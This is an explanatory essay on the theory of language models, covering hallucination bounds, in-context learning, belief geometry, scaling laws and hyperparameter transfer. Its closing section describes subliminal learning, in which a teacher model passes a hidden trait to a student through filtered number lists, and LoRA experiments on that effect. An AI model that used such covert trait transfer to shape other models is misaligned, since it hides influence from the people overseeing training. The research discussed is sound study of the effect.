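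These results date from 2023 and concern models that answered at once. A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did much better overall, especially on rare tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, perhaps only because the tasks were now too easy. When sorting was made harder by using only words that began with "i", the model was again better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It formed acronyms from the first or second letters of words almost without error, but used far more tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task.

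Stronger models would need even harder tests, and a model that decodes a message by running a line of code may show no effect. The prediction is only that some cases are harder than others for a given model. It does not include the size of the difference, and nobody derived the figures of 51 and 13 per cent from the training objective.

Next-word training may also not be the cause, since people who decipher messages guess at familiar words too. The effect of a task's frequency is easier to test by experiment, because researchers can change how often the task appears in the training text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) added two artificial tasks, a comparison task and modular addition, to the text at chosen frequencies. Larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not, so how much a task's frequency matters depends on the size of the model.

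Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure models' preferences by giving three small models strings of random letters and asking which shift had produced them. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so any preference must already be in the model. All three models favoured some shifts over others. Google's Gemma 3 4B strongly preferred a single shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. The experiment does not show how accurately the models decode real messages.

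### Birthdays that appear once

The training objective implies a rate for some errors. For example, a chatbot asked for an obscure person's birthday may confidently give a wrong date. This is a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact. Kalai and Vempala (2024) gave a statistical explanation of such errors in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalised it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by relating the task of writing true statements to that of recognising them.

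Let V be the set of true texts and E the set of plausible false ones, and assume that all the training text is true. We can make a recognition test by tossing a coin for each question. If it lands heads, we show a text drawn from the same source as the training data, and if it lands tails, we show a random text from E. We can use a language model to answer the questions by accepting a text whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E.

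The model can fail by accepting false texts. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of E that it accepts is no greater than its probability of writing one of them. It can also fail by rejecting true texts. Suppose real text falls below the cut-off 10 per cent of the time. A model that imitates real text well should then write texts below the cut-off about 10 per cent of the time. At most |V| of the texts down there are true, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for no more than |V|/|E|. The rest of what the model writes there must be false. Adding up both kinds of failure gives

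P(model writes a false text) ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between how often real text and the model's own text fall below the cut-off. In this sense, a model with a small δ is calibrated. Next-token training tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by scaling up the probabilities on one side of the cut-off.

Now suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. These 20 per cent tell us how many birthdays the text is missing. Let q be the share of all such statements, in the long run, that concern a particular person. With N statements in the text, this person adds on average

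q(1 − q)^(N−1)

to the share of birthdays that appear exactly once, and

q(1 − q)^N

to the probability that the next statement concerns somebody new. For small q the two are almost equal. Summing over everyone, about 20 per cent of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthday was not in the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

For those people, the model cannot tell a true date from a false one, so it is wrong half the time in that part of the recognition test. Its error rate on the whole test is therefore at least 0.2 × ½ = 0.1. Each question has one true answer and 364 false ones, ignoring leap years, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.3 per cent. A model that always names a date must therefore be wrong on at least 20 − 0.3 = 19.7 per cent of such questions, less δ. The model may remember the birthdays that appear once, but their number matters because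 it indicates how many birthdays never appeared.

The bound assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that nothing else in the text helps to guess them. This is true of birthdays but not of sums. The bound also assumes that people ask about each individual in proportion to how often the training text mentions them, and that the training text is true. Real text repeats many falsehoods, and a model can learn those too.

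Calibration is the assumption most open to objection. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it does not imitate the training text. Later training can push a chatbot towards saying "I don't know", or let it look up the answer. Kalai and colleagues think chatbots still guess partly because of how developers grade them. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent. This explains why hallucination might persist, but experiments would have to show whether changing the grading would cure it.

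### Does computability make errors inevitable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that no model can be free of hallucination, however it is trained. They list all computable language models, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all inputs, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to each input sᵢ as something other than hᵢ's answer, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one input.

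This definition of "correct" is constructed only to contradict the models, and nothing in the argument connects it to birthdays or to anything else people ask about. A further theorem states that, for some such definition, every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. The printed proof uses input number k to contradict model number k mod (k + 1), but that remainder is always k, so it contradicts each model only once. The proof would work if it took the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, which returns to each model infinitely often.

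Mohsin and colleagues also use Turing's halting problem, whose correct answers do not depend on the models. Any model that always answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a program finishes must be wrong about infinitely many programs. But a model can also answer "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues rightly regard this as a sign of incompleteness, but it is not a false answer.

Another of their theorems, like the argument about birthdays, concerns arbitrary facts. According to the theorem, learning m yes-or-no facts with an error of at most ε takes at least on the order of m/ε² examples. This cannot be right if the examples are true and all the facts are equally common. About 9,900 random examples are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing every one of 1,000 facts, and a learner that has memorised them all makes no errors, so it needs no more examples however small ε is.

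Majumdar (2026) objects in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that the computability arguments prove only that failures must exist, not how many to expect on a given task. The argument from birthdays does give a rate, but it requires stronger assumptions.

By contrast, a theory called language generation in the limit implies that errors can eventually be avoided. An opponent secretly picks a language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, and the generator has to produce new strings from the same language. Suppose each possible language consists of all multiples of some number d. A generator that has seen 12 and 30 can safely write 18, because any d that divides 12 and 30 also divides their difference. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), every countable list of languages has an algorithm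 that makes no errors after some point.

A cautious generator can miss much of the true language, however. If d is 1, a generator that writes only multiples of 6 misses five sixths of the numbers until it sees more examples. Kleinberg and Wei prove that, for some lists of languages, any generator that eventually stops making errors must produce almost none of the strings in arbitrarily large regions of the true language. This fits with the argument about birthdays. A generator that is free to choose its subjects can avoid people it has no information about, whereas a calibrated model has to write about them as often as they appear in its training text.

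### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same, which is called in-context learning. Given "France – Paris, Japan – Tokyo, Turkey –", it has to work out whether the list gives capitals or largest cities. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proposed, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, that next-token training teaches models to do this because documents usually stick to one subject. The model infers what kind of document it is reading and continues accordingly:

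P(next | prompt) = Σ P(next | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt), summed over the possible tasks

The first two examples fit both a list of capitals and a list of largest cities. If 70 per cent of such lists are of capitals and 30 per cent are of largest cities, the model should give "Ankara" a probability of about 0.7 and "Istanbul" about 0.3. Adding "Australia – Canberra" to the prompt should bring "Ankara" close to 1, because Canberra is not Australia's largest city. Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference finds the right task as the number of examples grows, provided the text comes from a mixture of simple random processes that they specify.

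Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) gave a different account in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. Suppose each example is a pair of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to find a slope w such that wx predicts y. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the sum of the squared errors gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ. The prediction for a new x is then

Σᵢ (η x xᵢ) yᵢ

This is a weighted sum of the yᵢ, in which each weight depends on the product of x and xᵢ. An attention head without the softmax computes the same sum if x is the query, xᵢ the key and yᵢ the value. Only the temporary slope w changes, and it exists nowhere except in the model's intermediate values. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers without the softmax on such problems and found that a single layer closely matched one step of gradient descent.

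With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and η = 0.1, the prediction is 3 after one step of gradient descent, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three, and it approaches 6 with more steps. A Bayesian who expects the slope to be near 0, and is as uncertain about it as about the noise in each y, predicts 5. Adding a suitable penalty for large slopes makes gradient descent approach 5 as well. In Marr's terms, the Bayesian account describes what the model should compute, and gradient descent is one algorithm for computing it, so both could be true of the same network.

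A language model might learn from the examples in a prompt by fitting them through gradient descent, or it might use them mainly to recognise a familiar task. These two explanations sometimes make different predictions. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy on many tasks fell only slightly. Fitting random labels by gradient descent should have made accuracy fall sharply, but a model that mainly recognises the task could still do well. However, larger models can learn to follow reversed labels from a prompt, so task recognition is not the whole explanation.

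Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared prompting a language model of 7 billion weights with training it on the same examples. Changing the order of the examples affected prompting and training differently. This is evidence against a close match between in-context learning and gradient descent in models trained on real text, although the match is good in networks trained only on regression.

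Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the Bayesian account in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose a model reads the results of ten patients and gives the next one a 0.6 chance of recovery. We let it generate the eleventh result and then ask about the twelfth. Its answer might be 0.64 after a recovery and 0.54 after a failure, but the average should stay the same:

0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.6

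Several large models violated this condition. That rules out Bayesian inference that treats the patients as interchangeable, but not all Bayesian inference, because a model's next-token probabilities always define some consistent distribution over whole texts. The violation means only that the model's predictions for the twelfth patient differed from those for the eleventh. This difference would be a mistake for a doctor, but it need not be one for a predictor of text, because the order of a list in ordinary documents often carries information.

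The Bayesian account does much better when researchers know what a model ought to believe. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models had to decide how much to bet on a hammer after a key had repeatedly failed. The rule for which tool worked changed either 5 or 30 per cent of the time. Suppose a key fails one time in five when the rule has not changed, and always fails when it has. After one failure, the probability that the rule has changed is 21 per cent if the rate of change is 5 per cent, and 68 per cent if it is 30 per cent. The average bets of 18 models followed the ideal belief for their own task almost exactly.

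Training with rewards for successful outcomes then made the models switch to the hammer less where switching did not help and more where it did. When a switch was rarely needed, this training cut the small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. So a prediction based on the next-token objective can be correct for a model at one stage of training and wrong after the next.

### The shape of a belief

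Theory can even predict something about the model's internal states, provided we know exactly what produces the text. Imagine a machine with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then prints a letter, which matches its new state with probability 0.85 and is one of the other two letters with probability 0.075 each. Someone who sees only the letters can never be certain of the state, but can use Bayes' rule to keep track of the probabilities:

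| Letters seen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A, A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Each row is a belief state. Its three numbers add up to 1 (apart from rounding), so we can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Every new letter moves the point according to a fixed formula. Plotting the points for all possible strings gives a fractal, a figure that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself. We can calculate its exact shape from the machine's probabilities before training a network.

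In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the letters of such a machine, without specifying that the machine had three states. They then looked for a single linear map from the network's internal vector after each string to a point in the triangle. The mapped points formed the predicted fractal, which became clearer as training went on.

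Although the researchers fitted the map to the shape they hoped to find, most of the fine structure must already be in the vectors, because the same map has to place every string correctly and can only stretch, rotate, shift and flatten the cloud. It is harder to tell whether the network represents beliefs about the machine or just the machine's next-letter probabilities, which also form a pattern. The two can be separated using a source that prints two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Whatever the first bit is, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network that represented only next-bit probabilities could discard the first bit. A full belief state includes it, because the third bit depends on it. Shai and colleagues found that a network trained on a source of this kind did represent the full belief states, though it spread them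 over several layers.

The theory of prediction alone doesn't specify how a transformer should compute these beliefs. Bayes' rule updates them one letter at a time, whereas attention processes all earlier letters at once. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) restricted the equations to updates that attention can carry out in parallel. They used these equations to predict the different shape that appears after the first attention layer, and the attention pattern. Explaining these details requires both the training data and the architecture.

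### No theory of ordinary text

These researchers could not have drawn the corresponding figure for a model trained on English, because nobody knows the process that produces English. A few probabilities define the three-state machine, and coin tosses and repeating patterns are just as easy to describe. But a newspaper contains rules of grammar, facts that follow from no rule, quotations and jokes, and there is no mathematical description of the whole from which to calculate the ideal next-word probabilities.

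Researchers therefore rely on substitutes. McCoy and colleagues used another language model, RoBERTa, to find unlikely words for their sentences, so their measure of what is likely also came from a trained network. *Why Larger Models Learn More* points out that even counting how often a task occurs in training text is difficult, because the same task can appear in many forms. This is one reason for adding artificial tasks.

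The same gap limits Majumdar's attempt to calculate how reliable any model could be at a given task. If X is the prompt and Y the desired answer, the proposed ceiling is

R* = 1 − H(Y | X)/H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits, and H(Y | X) is what remains after reading the prompt. If the answer is equally likely to be any of 16 texts and the prompt narrows these to two, the uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 1, so R* is 0.75. Majumdar separates the missing part into information that someone could supply, for example by looking up a fact, and matters of taste that have no fixed answer. From assumptions about the statistics of tasks, the paper also derives the exponents of scaling laws. But to calculate R* for requests to a chatbot one would need to know how prompts and good answers go together, which is again a distribution nobody has. A low ceiling is not always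 a fault either, since there are many good poems about the sea.

Even complete knowledge of the text would leave some questions open. A builder who shouts "Slab!" may want a colleague to bring one or to get out of its way. If both are equally common, no listener who has only the word can be right more than half the time. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, turn this into a general bound on how well any representation of an utterance can reveal what the speaker meant. They split the uncertainty about a meaning M, given an utterance U and its context C, into two parts:

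H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first is the ambiguity that remains even in context, and the second is what the context adds to the words. No amount of text can remove either part for a listener who has only the utterance. The bound restricts a chatbot less than it may seem to, because Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as context, which a chatbot can usually read.

Some predictions need little theory of text. The Good–Turing estimate requires a count of birthdays and the assumption that the statements are independent draws from one source, but no grammar or account of what people write about. Predicting whether a chatbot will refuse a question about killing a computer process is much harder, because nobody knows a short list of text statistics that would predict the refusal.

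## Laws of training and scale

A model's average loss on ordinary text falls very regularly as developers use larger models and more data, although nobody has a theory of such text. Simon and colleagues cite regularities like this as part of their case for learning mechanics, their proposed theory of training. They present five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging, but concede that engineers still find most of their methods by trial and error.

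### Five lines of evidence

One line comes from simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies by a matrix. The smallest example has two weights in a row, and training should bring their product p to a target s. If both weights start at the same small value, gradient descent with very small steps gives

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

The product grows slowly at first, because p is a factor in its rate of growth, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from p = 0.001, it takes 1.0 units of time to get halfway to a target of 4, but 3.5 units for a target of 1. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, from suitable starting weights, larger linear networks split into many such equations, one for each pattern in the data. These networks therefore learn the strongest patterns first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions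 before complicated ones.

Very wide networks provide another line of evidence, because in the limit of infinite width one can describe the whole population of neurons without following each one. The gas law PV = nRT relies on a similar simplification, since it assumes infinitely many particles but describes real gases well. How a network behaves in this limit depends on how its starting weights shrink as it gets wider. In the "lazy" limit, the network's internal features stay almost fixed during training, while in the "rich" limit they adapt to the data, which is necessary for a useful network.

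Researchers have also found simple laws by measurement. Scaling laws are the best known, and another concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. One step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ along a direction with curvature λ. If η is 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so the weight swings back and forth by less each time, while a curvature of 21 gives −1.1 and the swings grow. The swings start to grow when the curvature passes 2/η, which is 20 here. When networks train on their whole data set at every step, their sharpness typically rises to about this boundary and stays there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising much better than why it rises.

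The remaining two lines of research concern theories of the settings engineers choose, such as the step size, and similarities between networks built differently. For example, as language models improve, their internal states become more like those of vision models, though how similar they look depends on the measure.

Almost all of this evidence concerns averages. Simon and colleagues warn that most averages don't seem to obey any simple law either, so theorists have to look for the ones that do.

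### Fragments or a theory?

Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that large networks worth measuring are recent, that many more researchers now study them, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. They accept that theorists understand only objects far simpler than a language model, but point out that theories of single components already help engineers train large models. Some critics want a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues think both are necessary. Other critics expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues doubt that AI would do this alone, and add that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can read.

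The remaining objection is that what matters is a model's high-level behaviour, which a theory of weights and gradients can't describe. Proponents of learning mechanics concede more to this objection than to the others. They leave the study of personality and goals to a "psychology" of models, and say that learning mechanics is the level furthest from it.

*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) judges the same field more harshly. The essay argues for American spending on mathematics and presents no new research on models. Park grants that existing tools reveal circuits, features and scaling curves, but writes that "fragments are not a theory". In his view, there is no systematic mathematical account of how networks form concepts, why some abilities appear abruptly, or which forms of reasoning will appear at a given size. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey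 of the theory of language models, also describes the field's results as scattered across separate topics.

Simon and colleagues agree with Park that no unified framework exists, so their positions are closer than the titles suggest. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems and, based on the evidence so far, expect a theory to solve them within about a decade. Park makes no such forecast. The scaling laws are a good test of how much the existing partial theories can do, because companies rely on them when spending large sums.

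### A formula for the loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or the computation spent on training it. The best-known form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the average loss per token, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. E is what would remain with an infinitely large model and infinitely much text, because even a perfect predictor can't know every next word.

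*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) fitted this formula to more than 400 models, most of them small. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The researchers then trained a much larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
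= 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model assigns the true next token a geometric mean probability of about 14 per cent, since e^−1.94 = 0.14. With unlimited model size and training data, this would rise to about 18 per cent.

The formula also suggests how to divide a budget. Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D, so adding 1 per cent to the model and taking 1 per cent from the data costs nothing. The division is best when such an exchange no longer helps, which is when

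αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The best model size therefore grows with the computation C as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). Jared Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated a at 0.73, which meant that developers with 100 times the computation should make the model 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods and found values from 0.46 to 0.50, which meant that model size and the amount of text should grow by about the same factor. This implied that the leading models of the time were too large for their data. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the weights. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task.

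So the advice was right, but the published formula was not quite. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla this gives a loss of 1.97 instead of 1.94. The shortage of data now adds about 0.08, the same as the limited size of the model, whereas in the old fit it added twice as much as the size did. The two sides of the condition for the best division of compute are now both about 0.028, so Chinchilla had close to the ideal amount of data, about 20 tokens per weight. The original fit recommended about 70, which contradicted the other two methods in the same paper.

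The original researchers confirmed the cause. Their fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early. Rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error. The early stop also explains why they had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently extracted the data from a figure and found an interval more than forty times as wide. Its central estimate of a was again about 0.50, which still supports the advice to increase size and data together.

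### How far ahead the formula can see

The two fits agree closely about Chinchilla but disagree about models trained with more computation. Enough computation could bring the loss down to 1.80 under the original fit, but not under the corrected one, because its E, the limit below which the loss cannot fall, is higher than that.

Better fitting can't remove all such disagreements, because a curve that falls slowly toward a lower floor can look almost the same over the measured range as one that falls quickly toward a higher floor. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs. For each, they fitted the formula in the standard way and then searched for other parameter values that fitted the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, the computation needed to reach a given loss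 differed between equally good fits by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

Some of this came from imperfect fitting. The standard procedure starts from a grid of guesses and improves each one step by step, without any guarantee of finding the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a slower program that divides up the possible parameter values and discards every region that provably can't contain the best fit. They found that the standard fits had errors 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. But even on artificial data, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible error gave estimates of the computation needed that differed by a factor of 75. A company planning a training run 300 times larger than its experiments would therefore benefit from seeing the whole range of forecasts. Smaller extrapolations are safer because the curves diverge less.

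Engineers also fit formulas to other choices, such as the mix of training data. Gan and colleagues describe a formula that predicts a model's loss on one kind of text, such as code, from the shares of web pages, books and code in its training data. Engineers fit the formula's constants on small models, then use it to choose the mix for a large one.

### Fitting an exponent and deriving it

The Chinchilla formula doesn't explain why α is about 0.35 rather than 0.1 or 2. Kepler similarly found simple laws of planetary motion decades before Newton derived them from gravity. Researchers have proposed several explanations of the power laws, based for instance on how many dimensions the data really occupy, or on rare skills that a model learns one after another. A stricter test of these theories is whether they predict the right exponent before anyone trains the models.

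Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive one such exponent from two measurements of text. The first is how quickly the connection between two words weakens as they get further apart. They find that the strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly like n^−κ. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect connections only up to the distance at which n^−κ = P^−½, which is

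n* = P^(1/2κ)

The second measurement is how much earlier text helps. With n previous tokens to go on, the remaining uncertainty about the next token exceeds its lowest possible value by an amount that falls like n^−γ. If the model makes good use of everything within the distance n*, its excess loss is proportional to

(n*)^−γ = P^(−γ/2κ)

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI models, they measured κ = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185. A hundred times more text should let a model use about 14 times as much context and reduce its excess loss to 43 per cent of its earlier value. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. They trained small transformers of two designs on different amounts of this text, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error. After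 rescaling, the curves for different context lengths also coincided, as the theory requires.

The researchers derived the exponent without fitting any part of it to the curve it predicts. They still needed trained models to estimate γ, because nobody can count how often every possible 20-token passage occurs. They estimated it from the losses of networks trained on the same text. Several architectures gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

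The theory also covers only part of the Chinchilla formula. It assumes that the model is large enough and trains long enough for data to be the only limit, so it does not predict α. It predicts the slope of the loss curve but not its height. In the experiments, n* reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models process 100,000 or more. In WikiText, the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. The assumption that a model quickly learns everything within n* probably fails for shallow networks.

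Simon and colleagues write that no framework can yet robustly predict these exponents in realistic settings, but they cite this work as progress. The two statements are compatible because the only derivation so far works for small models on two collections of text, and there is still none for commercial models.

### A theory that engineers use

Engineers have to choose a learning rate, the step size η of gradient descent. Training takes too long if the rate is too small and becomes unstable if it is too large. The best value normally changes with the network's width (the number of neurons in each layer), and trying many values on a huge model would be too expensive.

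The reason for the change can be outlined with a neuron that adds up n inputs. At the start its weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel, and n weights of size s give a total of about s√n. To keep that total steady as n grows, the starting weights should shrink like 1/√n. A training step moves all the weights in a coordinated way, and with common training methods n changes of size η add up to about ηn. The learning rate in the inner layers should therefore shrink like 1/n, which means a network 32 times as wide needs steps 1/32 as large.

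The theory behind μP, short for Maximal Update Parameterization, works out the right power of the width for each kind of layer. It writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

and asks which exponents c keep training sensible as the width becomes infinite. Apart from choices that make training explode or achieve nothing, all of them lead to either the lazy or the rich limit. μP gives the rich one. Engineers can then find η₀ on a small model and use the same value for a large one, a practice known as hyperparameter transfer. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which the best learning rate for ordinary transformers fell as they got wider, while under μP it stayed almost the same.

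This is one of the few cases in which engineers can use a theorem about infinitely wide networks to choose a learning rate. But the theorem doesn't fully explain why the method works so well. It describes the limit of infinite width, whereas a small test model is useful only if the best η₀ stops changing much at small widths. Some evidence suggests that a few properties of the weight matrices settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best learning rate. Even a complete explanation of how to train a model efficiently wouldn't predict the model's behaviour, because two models trained with the same η₀ could behave quite differently.

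### From losses to abilities

Users notice whether a model's answer is right, and the formula for the loss doesn't determine this. Suppose one token in a million belongs to a certain kind of puzzle. If a model's loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0, its average loss would fall by only 0.000005, too little to see on a graph.

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher but was not better at every task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla still did worse in four of the subjects, including formal logic and university mathematics. The lower loss also made no clear difference to toxic language. In 25,000 texts that each model wrote without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

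People also forecast such scores badly. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1 per cent by June 2022 and 63.4 per cent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 figure more than a year early.

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance while large ones did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from the way answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and is marked correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a correct answer goes from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent to 35 per cent. A score that gave credit for each correct token would rise steadily.

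This explains many sudden improvements, but someone who wants a working program still needs the complete answer to be correct. Some jumps also have causes other than scoring. The equation for two weights in a row produces a long period of little change and then a fast rise, though every step follows the same smooth rule. The networks that learned to add on a circle also improved suddenly after a long period of gradual internal change. So an ability may appear abruptly even when the process behind it is smooth, and a forecaster who doesn't know what to measure in that process will still miss it.

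Another approach is to extrapolate abilities directly instead of the loss. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days. Later estimates by Anthropic, and by the UK AI Security Institute for a stricter version of the horizon, put the doubling time at about four months.

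Growth has stayed roughly exponential, but forecasts depend heavily on the rate. A horizon of one hour becomes 11 hours after two years if it doubles every seven months, 64 hours if it doubles every four, and almost 300 if it doubles every 89 days. The curve also explains less than a scaling law does. Its input is the calendar date, which stands in for money, chips, data and new ideas, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if one of these changed. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the newest models are the hardest to place on the curve.

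### Two surprises

Two discoveries from 2025 show what theory can do when a model's behaviour changes in unintended ways. One is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated text. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The trait usually didn't transfer if the teacher and student came from different original models.

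They also proved a theorem about it. Suppose the student has weights θ₀, and the teacher has the same weights after one small training step in some direction d. Let J be the table that records how much each output on a given text changes with each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jd. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJd, and the overlap of this with the teacher's step is

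d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

Because a square can't be negative, imitating the teacher never moves the student against the direction the teacher took, whatever the text is about. For example, in a model with two weights and one output, if d = (1, 2) and J = (3, 0.5), then Jd is 4 and the student moves in the direction (12, 2). The overlap of that direction with d is 12 + 4 = 16, which is the square of Jd.

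The theorem makes the effect much less mysterious, and its assumption that teacher and student start from the same weights fits the failure of traits to transfer between different models. But it covers only one small step of training, and it leaves open whether the overlap is large enough to notice. It also assumes that training produced the teacher's trait. A teacher that is only instructed to love owls still has the weights θ₀, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

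Later experiments show how much this leaves undecided. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure on open models, with 10,000 lists of numbers for each animal. Like many engineers, they trained with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α is a constant that sets the size of the correction. B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

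The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. A model from the Qwen family mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training, and in 9.1 per cent after training at rank 4, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 22.0 per cent at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on Qwen's standard opening instruction, which states the model's name and was used in training. Without that instruction, the 50.4 per cent fell to 12.9. Applying the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. The effect never appeared for dolphins.

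Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. They have good evidence for this in the open models they tested. It is less clear whether the conclusion holds for OpenAI's models, in which the original researchers reliably found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. Either way, nobody could have predicted the ranks or the role of the word "Qwen" from the theorem.

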